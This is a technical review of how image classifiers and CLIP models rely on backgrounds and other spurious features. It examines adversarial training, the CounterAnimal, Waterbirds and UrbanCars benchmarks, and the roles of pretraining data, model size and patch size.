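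The second model is probably closer to image classification, because ordinary networks use backgrounds. It might also explain why some L∞-trained versions of Wide ResNet-50 appeared to rely less on backgrounds, but nobody has shown this. Wang and colleagues tested only linear classifiers on synthetic data, and they say separability is hard to measure in real images. So nobody can tell in advance whether L∞ training on a given set of photographs will help or harm.

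### Evidence beyond ResNets

No published test appears to directly measure how adversarial training changes the reliance of transformers, ConvNeXts or CLIP encoders on backgrounds or other spurious features. The nearest evidence comes from ObjectNet, on which *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares standard networks with versions adversarially trained at an L∞ limit of 4/255. In the table, the relative score is ObjectNet accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy.

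| Model | ImageNet, standard → adversarial | ObjectNet, standard → adversarial | Relative score, standard → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 66.1% | 17.9% → 9.1% | 0.24 → 0.14 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% → 77.1% | 26.3% → 16.5% | 0.31 → 0.21 |
| ViT-S | 74.4% → 70.2% | 13.1% → 11.5% | 0.18 → 0.16 |
| ViT-B | 75.8% → 73.4% | 13.2% → 12.7% | 0.17 → 0.17 |

ConvNeXt-B follows the same pattern as ResNet-50, while the transformers lose little or nothing beyond their drop on ImageNet. Adversarial training may affect transformers differently, but the standard ViTs in this comparison, trained only on ImageNet-1k, were already poor on ObjectNet and had less accuracy to lose. With ImageNet-21k pretraining and no adversarial training, ViT-B reached 27.4%. ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, so none of these drops can be attributed to backgrounds alone.

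The same study adversarially fine-tunes a CLIP image encoder, but only to test whether CLIP is a good starting point for adversarial training. The direct evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features therefore comes mainly from ResNets, plus one network trained against L2 attacks from each of a few other convolutional families.

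## Zero-shot CLIP

Zero-shot CLIP can't learn correlations that exist only in a task's labelled images, but it can learn those in its own training data. In 2021, its results on variants of ImageNet suggested it relied less on spurious features than ordinary classifiers did. Zero-shot CLIP transformers later had the lowest RCS on Salient ImageNet-1M, and in 2024 results on the CounterAnimal dataset appeared to show that unusual backgrounds mislead CLIP more than they do models trained on ImageNet. Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers chose the test images.

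### The contrastive objective

Let u_i be the vector of image i and v_j the vector of caption j, both scaled to length 1, so that their product u_i·v_j is the cosine similarity. CLIP divides it by a learned number τ to get the score s_ij = u_i·v_j / τ. For a batch of N pairs, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ) + log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji) ) ].

The left-hand term treats the N captions as classes and rewards the model for picking the image's own caption. The right-hand term does the reverse, rewarding the model for picking a caption's own image from the N images. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs.

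CLIP's training loss falls whenever anything in the image helps to identify its caption, whether or not it is part of the object. The model can therefore learn to associate a setting with a class name.

Zero-shot CLIP can rely on an image's background because captions mention the setting. If many captions read "polar bear on the snow", snow in an image helps the model match it to its caption, even when the bear is in plain view. The text encoder is also trained on captions that contain "polar bear" and "snow" together, and may give them similar vectors. The prompt "A photo of a polar bear." can then match snowy images better than grassy ones, although it doesn't mention snow.

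It can also happen when captions only imply the setting. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best score for image x and caption t is, up to a constant,

log [ p(t | x) / p(t) ],

which measures how much more likely the caption becomes once the image is known. Suppose that snow appears in 90% of photographs captioned "polar bear" and in 3% of all photographs. If the bear is too small or blurred to recognise, the snow alone makes that caption 30 times as likely as usual and adds log 30, or about 3.4, to the best score.

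The other captions in a batch probably strengthen such links, because most of them describe something unrelated, such as a kitchen or a car, and the model can rule them out from the snow alone. A classifier trained on ImageNet, by contrast, has to separate each image from all the other classes, including similar animals, at every step.

### Effective robustness and the 2021 comparison

Effective robustness corrects for differences in clean accuracy. Researchers fit a curve β to a reference set of models, usually trained on ImageNet, that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from clean accuracy. Then

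effective robustness = A_shift − β(A_clean).

If reference models with 76% clean accuracy typically score 40% on the shifted set, a model with the same clean accuracy that scores 55% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 15 points.

Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on seven shifted versions of ImageNet and found that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Their best zero-shot model matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, at 76.2%. On ObjectNet it scored 72.3% against the ResNet's 32.6%, and on ImageNet-A 77.1% against 2.7%. The difference was much smaller on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, where CLIP scored 70.1% and the ResNet 64.3%.

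Radford and colleagues argued that a zero-shot model shouldn't be able to exploit correlations that hold only in ImageNet. This gave reason to expect less reliance on spurious features, but none of the seven test sets measures that reliance. The sets change the style, viewpoint or difficulty of the images, and none keeps the object fixed while changing the background. The way ImageNet-A was selected also puts the ResNet at a disadvantage. Radford and colleagues cautioned that CLIP's large and varied training data, or its use of language, might explain the result.

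*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) comes closer to a direct measurement. It ranks the images within each class by how strongly they show common spurious cues, and compares the accuracy of 89 models at the two ends of the ranking:

effective robustness = acc_bot − β(acc_top),

where acc_top is the accuracy on images with the most spurious cues and acc_bot the accuracy on those with the fewest. Zero-shot CLIP was at the high end and adversarially trained ResNets were at the bottom. CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly when a linear layer trained on ImageNet replaced the text prompts. But the ranked images come from ImageNet, so they test the cues that ImageNet models had the chance to learn. CLIP may rely on other cues, from its own training data.

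### How CounterAnimal was built

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, set out to find those cues. They built CounterAnimal in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, for animals named in ImageNet's class list and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or took up too little of the picture.
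3. They labelled each background by hand as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water, sky or human (an insect on someone's hand, for example).
4. They classified the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. The candidate labels were all 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept the classes whose accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds.

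For each remaining class, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the hard group. Some later work calls these groups "common" and "counter". The dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The ViT-B/32 recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but only 41.8% of those in trees.

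Wang and colleagues grouped the backgrounds into easy and hard by CLIP's accuracy, not by how common each background is. To check whether the easy backgrounds are also the more common ones, they counted the backgrounds in the 100 images that best matched each class name in LAION-5B, a larger collection. The easy background was more frequent in 36 of the 44 classes they list. For polar bears, they counted 17 images with snow and one with grass. Arctic foxes were one of the exceptions, with 23 images on snow (easy) and 26 on grass (hard).

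### Accuracy drops on CounterAnimal

The table shows a selection of the models. DataComp-1B and DFN-5B are image-text collections that their makers filtered strictly for quality.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 64.0% | 40.7% | 23.3 |
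| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, larger images | DFN-5B | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
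| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every CLIP model in the main comparison lost accuracy on the hard group, including those with a different architecture or different training data from the model used to choose the groups. Larger models and models trained on filtered data generally lost less. ImageNet models lost between 7.7 and 20.3 points, with the largest drop for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the spurious features in CounterAnimal.

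### Choosing groups by a model's own errors

Wang and colleagues defined the groups by a CLIP model's errors, so the comparison favours ImageNet models. They did this because they wanted a dataset of CLIP's own spurious features, but it meant the dataset could not include cues that mislead ImageNet models but not CLIP.

Chance probably also explains some of the 30-point drop for the model used to choose the groups. The groups average about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs per class. If a model classifies half of them correctly, the difference in accuracy between the two groups has a standard error of about 6 points, which is more than the 5-point threshold for keeping a class. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds inflates the difference further. Models that make similar mistakes will share part of the drop that is due to chance. When Wang and colleagues averaged 80 prompts instead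 of using one, the drop for the model used to choose the groups shrank to 23.5 points, and they say their procedure mainly overfitted the prompt.

They tested how the choice of groups affected the results by building a second dataset, CounterAnimal-I, in the same way but using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the groups. The ResNet-50's drop rose from 15.4 points on the first dataset to 27.7 on the second. The table compares pairs of models on both datasets. The two models in each of the upper three pairs share an architecture, and those in each of the lower three have easy-group accuracies within 1.5 points of each other. Every CLIP model except the last was trained on OpenAI's data.

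| CLIP model | ImageNet model | Drops when CLIP chose the groups (CLIP / ImageNet) | Drops when ResNet-50 chose the groups (CLIP / ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 23 / 15 | 18 / 28 |
| ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | 24 / 15 | 20 / 23 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | 17 / 10 | 17 / 18 |
| ResNet-50x64, a much larger ResNet | ViT-L/32 | 13 / 14 | 13 / 21 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | ViT-B/16 | 13 / 10 | 12 / 18 |
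| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | ConvNeXt-B | 9 / 8 | 12 / 14 |

The ImageNet models outperform CLIP models with the same architecture by 7 to 8 points on groups chosen using CLIP. On groups chosen using the ResNet-50, CLIP outperforms the ResNet-50 itself by 9 points, but the ViTs by only 1 to 3. By this comparison, the ImageNet models do slightly better overall.

However, these CLIP models are much less accurate than their ImageNet counterparts, and less accurate models tend to have larger drops among both CLIP and ImageNet models. Among models with similar accuracy, the ImageNet models' lead on CounterAnimal shrinks to between 0 and 3 points, while CLIP's lead on CounterAnimal-I grows to between 3 and 8. This comparison favors CLIP, although the paired models differ in architecture and often in size. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that different CLIP models share weaknesses, but it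 does little to show that they rely on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do.

The two families also share many weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports how much each model's accuracy dropped on each class when the spurious cues were missing, and these drops had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of diverse models. This could help explain why ImageNet models also lose accuracy on groups defined by CLIP's errors.

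### Removing the background

Accuracy may drop between the groups for reasons other than the background. A vulture in a tree may be partly hidden by branches, and a flamingo photographed against the sky is often flying, which gives it a different outline from one standing in water.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by isolating the animals. They used a segmentation network to divide each photograph into objects, chose one object, filled everything else with grey, and cropped and enlarged the result. If the background caused the whole gap between the groups, the gap should disappear. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, it fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. For a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may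 be harder to classify whatever the background.

Their main procedure took as the object the cut-out to which CLIP gave the highest probability for the true class. Using the correct label this way could have distorted the result if the chosen cut-out was sometimes a piece of background, but a version that chose without the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points. A more serious problem is that an animal among branches is harder to cut out than one on open ground, so poor cut-outs could account for some of the remaining gap. But cropping also makes small animals larger, so the reduction in the gap may not come entirely from removing the background.

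Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They grouped the patches of each image into regions with similar content, blocked CLIP's attention to one region at a time, and measured the region's importance by how much the similarity between image and text fell. If the important regions of a misclassified image lay mostly outside the animal, they attributed the error to the background. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background accounted for only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors. Background errors therefore affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

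This method probably underestimates the background's role. If CLIP focuses mainly on a spotted cat but the grass changes its prediction from jaguar to cheetah, the method attributes the error to the animal. On RIVAL10, too, heatmaps centred on the object did not reliably show whether a model needed the background. Agarwal and colleagues' other experiment found much larger effects. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image generator to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The generator may have altered some of the objects, which would exaggerate the drop.

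Waterbirds gives clearer evidence that zero-shot CLIP uses backgrounds, because no model's errors defined its groups. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP:

| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested CLIP on Waterbirds, with prompts that named individual bird species. Removing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0% for ViT-L/14 and from 72.9% to 92.5% for CLIP's ResNet-50. So removing the background solves most of the problem on Waterbirds, where only the background differs between the groups, but less than half of it on CounterAnimal.

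### The argument about the objective

Wang and colleagues also argue that the contrastive objective offers no extra protection against spurious features. Their mathematical model has the same structure as the two-class model of adversarial perturbations. The core feature is centred on the label y with standard deviation σ_c. The spurious feature is centred on μa with standard deviation σ_s, where a equals y with probability p in training and −y otherwise. These features generate both the image and its caption, so the caption contains information about the setting as well as the object.

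The two encoders are linear, with weight matrices W_I and W_T. A simplified contrastive loss raises the average similarity of true pairs above that of mismatched pairs:

L = (average s_ij over mismatched pairs) − (average s_ii over true pairs) + (ρ/2)‖M‖²,

where M = W_Iᵀ W_T and the last term penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives M = C/ρ, where C is the covariance between images and captions. The model therefore gives weight to whatever varies together in both, and the setting qualifies just as the object does.

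The theorem assumes a very large dataset, p close to 1, σ_s smaller than σ_c, and a strong spurious feature, with μ at least (σ_c² + 2)/2. On images whose setting contradicts the label, the zero-shot error is then at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

κ = (σ_c² + 2 − 2μp) / √[(1 + σ_c²)²σ_c² + (2μp − 1)²σ_s²].

For example, with σ_c = 1, σ_s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p close to 1, κ is −0.4 and the error is at least 66%. When the setting agrees with the label, the corresponding formula gives an accuracy of at least 98%.

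The theorem shows that contrastive training can fail badly, but it assumes that the spurious feature is strong, almost perfectly reliable and less noisy than the core feature. A classifier trained on labels would probably also use such a feature. The theorem doesn't cover label-trained classifiers, so the claim that CLIP's objective gives no more protection than training on labels depends on experiments.

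In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ColoredCOCO, which has nine classes of objects on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had that class's own background colour. In the shifted test set, classes had the background colours of other classes. The table gives accuracy with the usual colours, then with the changed ones.

| Training on ColoredCOCO | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
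|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 69.7% → 68.3% | 73.1% → 71.2% |
| Contrastive, captions name the object | 95.7% → 0.8% | 97.9% → 21.0% |
| Contrastive, captions name object and colour | 94.1% → 0.2% | 97.1% → 1.7% |
| Class labels | 94.4% → 5.3% | 94.8% → 1.3% |

Contrastive training was about as vulnerable as training on labels. Captions that named the colour did not help the model separate it from the object. The ViT trained on captions that named only the object kept 21% accuracy, which is still far below its zero-shot result. Before this training, however, both models lost less than 2 points when the colours changed. The experiment therefore shows that the contrastive objective can't protect a model from strongly biased data, but not that zero-shot CLIP has learned such biases from its original data.

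Wang and colleagues considered whether a weak text encoder might be to blame, so in another experiment, with coloured handwritten digits, they replaced the captions with exact codes for the digit and the colour. Contrastive and ordinary training again gave similar results. With ten classes and strong correlations, for instance, reversing the colours of the two colour-biased digits reduced accuracy on them to 48.0% with contrastive training and 52.1% with ordinary training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because exact codes turn the contrastive loss into two ordinary classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour, so one would expect similar results.

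### Ambiguous words and text in images

Text prompts can also cause errors that have nothing to do with backgrounds. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for such errors inside four CLIP transformers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an image's internal vector x as a sum of a few components that people can often interpret:

x ≈ b + Σ_i a_i v_i.

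Here v_i is the direction of component i, a_i is how strongly the image activates it, and b is a constant. The autoencoder had 30,000 components, of which at most 64 were active for any image. To estimate how much a component contributes to the similarity y between image and prompt, they multiplied its activation by the gradient:

R_i = a_i · ∂y/∂a_i.

For each ImageNet class, they recorded the usual contribution of every component on training images of that class. They then looked at images of other things that CLIP matched to the class with high confidence, and flagged components whose contribution was unusually high, typically more than three standard deviations above the mean. After inspecting the flagged components by hand, they had over 220 failure cases of four kinds:

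- words with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine;
- compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where part of the name may match an image by itself;
- text in the image;
- spurious visual correlations.

Text in an image is a misleading cue when it matches the prompt but the object isn't there. CLIP learns to read because captions on the web often repeat the words on a sign, a package or a book cover, so reading helps it match images to captions. Reading helps a classifier trained on labels only when the text predicts one of its classes. Text on a sign next to an object is a spurious feature in the same sense as water behind a ship, although a brand name printed on a product is arguably part of the object.

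Dreyer and colleagues compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors, measuring how well each separated true images of a class from misleading ones. Text prompts were more robust to spurious visual correlations, but much less robust to ambiguous words and text in images. The result for ambiguous words makes sense, since a linear classifier learns the class "crane" from labelled pictures without using the word's meaning.

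The way they collected the misleading images may exaggerate both differences. They found the ambiguous words and the written text by searching for cases where text prompts failed, which puts text prompts at a disadvantage. For the spurious correlations, they added 50 known cases from Neuhaus and colleagues, who had looked for harmful features of ImageNet. Adding these cases puts classifiers trained on ImageNet labels at a disadvantage. As with CounterAnimal, the results depend partly on which models' errors were used to choose the test images.

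Larger CLIP models were less prone to every kind of failure, but none avoided them entirely. More detailed prompts also helped. Adding a template such as "an image of" worked well against errors caused by text in images, perhaps because the prompt then describes a picture of the thing instead of just naming it. The template was less helpful for words with more than one meaning.

### Multimodal chat models

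Chat models that accept images often use a CLIP encoder to process them, so they could share its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, by asking for the main object in each CounterAnimal photograph and scoring 20 candidate answers. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy group to 39.7% on the hard group, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. With the same 20 candidates, the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 86.4% to 72.1%. The chat models lost fewer percentage points than CLIP, but relative to accuracy on the easy group, MiniGPT-4 and CLIP both lost about 17% and LLaVA-1.5 lost 25%. Both chat models date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

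## Pretraining data, model size and patch size

CLIP models share a training method but vary widely in how well they handle misleading surroundings. They also differ in training data, number of parameters, type of image encoder and, for transformers, patch size. The evidence most consistently supports training data as the explanation. In the largest comparison, of 194 models, bigger models did much better on ImageNet but hardly any better on a test with two misleading cues. However, that test is small, and its results depend partly on the prompts.

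### Separating the data from the language

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's high effective robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, learning from captions, using text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

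To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, they needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images. They trained a CLIP ResNet-50 on these images with their text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the same images with their labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

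In another experiment, Fang and colleagues tested varied images without a language model. They started with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on about 15 million Flickr photographs with SimCLR, which uses no text, and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on the same photographs with full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

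Fang and colleagues also ruled out the other possible causes. In over a hundred experiments with prompts, any gain in effective robustness came only from lower accuracy on ImageNet. Contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. That left the kind of images in the training set, which they call the main cause.

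The argument is strong for the shifts tested, but a small benefit from language would have been hard to detect in the comparison of captions with labels, because the CLIP model trained on ImageNet's captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches. As in the 2021 comparison, the test sets don't isolate spurious features.

### Which web images matter

A web collection may simply contain images very similar to those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They combined ImageNet with about 200 million images from LAION-400M, and measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. For each test image t, they removed every web image x with

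s(t, x) > max_z s(t, z),

where z runs over ImageNet's training images. No remaining web image was then closer to a test image than ImageNet's own closest match.

Removing close matches to a test set of sketches eliminated 8.3 million training images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

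*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, changes how to read this result. The group found that an edited collection from the first study still contained around 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions, because removing sketches that resemble a test sketch of a dog leaves many sketches of other things. They therefore trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and compared CLIP models trained on 57 million photographs with models trained on 57 million random images from the web collection. On test sets cleaned in the same way, the photograph-only model scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on random images. On photographs, the photograph-only model scored 39.7% and the other 37.0%, and their effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2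 was similar.

CLIP handles drawings well largely because it has trained on drawings, but its advantage on unusual photographs doesn't depend on that training. By analogy, a CLIP model might need to train on photographs of animals in unusual places to recognise a polar bear on grass. Neither study tested this by removing images with unusual backgrounds from the training data.

### CelebA and UrbanCars

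In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested reliance on spurious features more directly. They ran 194 public models from the OpenCLIP repository zero-shot. The models span 16 families, 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and 24 training datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The researchers used ImageNet accuracy to measure general ability and worst-group accuracy on two other datasets to measure resistance to spurious features.

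The first dataset was CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, and the task this time was to distinguish blond hair from other hair. Gender is again the spurious feature, and the worst-performing group is usually blond men, the smallest of the four groups.

The second was UrbanCars, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a cut-out car pasted onto a scene, with a smaller cut-out object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" ones, such as trucks and vans. The background and the object can each be urban (an alley, a stop sign) or country (a forest road, a cow). The combinations of car, background and object form eight groups, which are equally large in the test set.

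In the training set, the background and the object each agree with the car 95% of the time. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on this set in the standard way reached 98.5% accuracy on images in the training proportions. Its accuracy was 8.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 10.1 points lower when only the object was, and 61.4 points lower when both were. Its worst-group accuracy was 20.0%.

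The zero-shot models did not use this training set, and the artificial look of the images may affect some of these models more than others. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test set of 1,000 images, or 125 per group. A group accuracy of 60% then has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences between two models could be due to chance.

### Correlations across the 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues measured how closely each design choice tracked performance with Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

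ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d_i is the difference between model i's rank on the design choice and its rank on the test. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Design choice | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
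| Image size | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Model size predicts ImageNet accuracy well but barely predicts performance on UrbanCars, while dataset size remains a moderate predictor. Dataset size may be predictive partly because models trained on very small datasets do badly on everything. For instance, those trained on 13 million unfiltered pairs average 3.8% on ImageNet.

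The published figures allow a rough correction, similar in spirit to effective robustness. If x is a design choice, y a worst-group accuracy and z the ImageNet accuracy, the partial correlation is

ρ_xy·z = (ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz) / √[(1 − ρ_xz²)(1 − ρ_yz²)].

ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.68 with the CelebA results and 0.27 with the UrbanCars results. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy, dataset size has a partial correlation of 0.29 with the CelebA results and 0.32 with the UrbanCars results, while the number of parameters has partial correlations of 0.03 and −0.19. Among models with similar ImageNet accuracy, those with more training data therefore tended to do better on both tests, while larger ones did no better on CelebA and slightly worse on UrbanCars.

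This is compatible with the finding that a random subset of a dataset gives the same effective robustness as the whole. The larger public datasets also differ in their sources and filtering, so their size is partly a proxy for the kind of data they contain.

Sarridis and colleagues also divided UrbanCars by which cues were misleading:

| Misleading cues | Correlation with model size | Correlation with dataset size |
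|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models did better when only the background was misleading, almost as consistently as when nothing was misleading. The benefit of size weakened mainly when the object was misleading. The low overall correlation is therefore poor evidence that larger models depend more on backgrounds, and it is compatible with CounterAnimal, where larger CLIP models generally lost less accuracy.

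### Errors caused by the prompts

Some errors on UrbanCars may not be caused by either cue. The prompts described urban cars as "compact", "sports" or "sedan" and country cars as "truck", "jeep" or "pickup". The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 68 country models, and 45 are neither pickups nor Jeeps. Most of these are SUVs, vans and minivans, which fit none of the prompts well. If a model calls a small SUV a compact car whatever the background, its worst-group accuracy falls without it relying on a spurious feature. Accuracy in the four country groups could help distinguish the two explanations, because poor prompts would lower accuracy in all four groups, while a misleading cue would lower it in only some.

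When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 prompt templates, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars results rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for dataset size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The general pattern held, but the claim that model size is irrelevant to UrbanCars depends on the prompts, because a correlation of 0.19 would be statistically significant with 194 independent models. The models aren't really independent, though, since many are versions of the same network for different image sizes.

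### Matched comparisons of model size

Sarridis and colleagues isolated the effect of model size by comparing transformers in 11 groups, each with the same model family, training dataset, image size and patch size. Moving to a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average, with gains in 25 of 26 comparisons. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars, where it rose in 12 comparisons, fell in 13 and did not change in one.

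The UrbanCars results are erratic, as a selection of the groups shows. CLIPA is a family of CLIP models trained with less compute, and SigLIP2 is a family of Google models whose loss is computed separately for each image-caption pair.

| Family and training data | Image size | UrbanCars worst group, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | 72.8% → 48.8% → 70.0% → 78.4% |
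| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | 52.8% → 79.2% → 58.4% |
| SigLIP2, WebLI | 256 | 82.4% → 34.4% → 50.4% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2 | 224 | 46.1% → 52.0% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2 | 378 | 76.8% → 31.2% |

The average of −4.2 points also depends on how the comparisons are weighted, since a group with four model sizes supplies six of the 26 and a group with two supplies only one. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each group gives −10.8 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. Most of the loss comes from SigLIP and SigLIP2, two related families trained on the same Google dataset. The nine comparisons within them average −14.9 points, and the other 17 average +1.5. The results give no reason to expect a larger model to resist these cues better, but they don't establish that it will resist them less.

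### Patch size

Seven other pairs of models differed only in patch size. Using patches of 32 × 32 pixels instead of 16 × 16 lowered UrbanCars worst-group accuracy by 6.8 points on average. ImageNet accuracy fell by 3.8 points, while CelebA worst-group accuracy rose by 1.6.

The table orders the pairs by the size of their training data. All are base-size transformers.

| Training data | UrbanCars, 16-pixel patches | UrbanCars, 32-pixel patches | Change in points |
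|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 51.2% | 29.6% | −21.6 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million | 71.2% | 54.4% | −16.8 |
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% | −14.4 |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% | +9.2 |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% | −1.2 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% | −1.6 |
| WebLI, 10 billion (SigLIP2) | 80.4% | 79.2% | −1.2 |

The whole loss with larger patches comes from the three model pairs trained on 400 million image-text pairs, which lost 17.6 points on average. The other four model pairs gained 1.3 points on average. One of these four, the DataComp pair, is suspect because its ImageNet accuracy also rose with larger patches, which happened in no other pair, so its two models probably differ in something besides patch size. The remaining three hardly changed. Small patches may help mostly when training data are limited, although seven model pairs are too few to be sure.

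Patch size may matter more on UrbanCars than on CelebA because the pasted car takes up less of the image than hair does in a close-up portrait. The car fits in a square half as wide as the image. In an image 224 pixels across, that square covers 49 patches that are 16 pixels wide, but only about 12 that are 32 pixels wide, so a larger patch is more likely to mix the car with its surroundings. On RIVAL10, ViTs with 32-pixel patches also had lower foreground sensitivity than those with 16-pixel patches.

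Increasing the image size, which also gives the network more patches, raised UrbanCars worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points on average over 25 matched comparisons. It made almost no difference on CelebA.

### Filtered and unfiltered data

Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, a dataset of similar size that they describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but the two sets of models also differ in other ways.

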